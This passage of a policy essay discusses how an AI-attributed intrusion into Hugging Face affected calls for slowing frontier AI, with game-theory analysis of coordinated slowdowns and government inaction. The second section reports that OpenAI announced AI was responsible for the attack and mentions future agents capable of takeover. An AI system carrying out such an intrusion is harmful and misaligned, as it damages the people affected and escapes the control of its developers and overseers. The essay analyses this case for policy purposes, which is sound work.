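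One pandemic can show that a huge number of deaths does not guarantee good preparation, but not how often warnings fail. The history of nuclear power is more encouraging. A few months after the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators began studying near misses systematically, as advisers had recommended before the accident. This fits the idea that a warning works better when somebody has already prepared a response, although the regulators might have set up the programme without that advice.

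### What followed the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack met some of these conditions better than a pandemic would. OpenAI announced that AI was responsible, so nobody could doubt it. The attack also happened before AI agents were capable of a takeover. But it injured nobody, and few people outside the industry noticed any effect on their lives.

The clearest results were at OpenAI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the company announced changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring after its investigation.

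Reporting rules might still miss the next case. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, American state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents, and the European Union's reporting duty has important limits. The article also cites incidents that came to light later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

The attack's contribution to calls for a slowdown is harder to judge. In July, nearly 1,400 technology workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. But such calls had begun before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A week before the disclosure, on 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project was proposing to slow the race to superintelligence. Some people do explicitly link the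 attack to their support for a slowdown. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that he supported the pacing effort because no company had a robust solution to the problems behind the attack.

Industry leaders went further in September. According to Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. The paper also mentions several earlier causes of concern, including researchers' resignations and the July letter, so the attack was not the only cause. Some investors called the talk of a slowdown an attempt by the leading companies to shape regulation in their favour.

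None of these leaders has committed to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing as committing the company to host evaluators, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and a hunter who doubts the others will take part goes after a hare instead.

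The stag hunt fits better if the leaders mean what they say. Russell himself reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis would stop if everyone else did, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would carry on. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, slowing down alone is worth nothing, and racing is worth 6 whatever the others do. The company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the others will too. If new evidence of danger cut the value of racing to 3, that threshold would fall to 30%. Evidence about AI can therefore make a slowdown easier, but each company also needs evidence about its rivals. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can provide evidence about rivals if they work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own thresholds.

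Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Less than five months had passed since the attack, and major laws often take longer, so this is weak evidence that the warning failed. Lifland thinks national action would not be enough in any case. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

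The unnamed head of one AI company is more pessimistic about governments. In a conversation Russell recounts in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive predicted that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered that the best case, because the alternative was a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe with no intervention before it. If he is right, governments will act only after a disaster, and would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe that had no smaller disaster before it.
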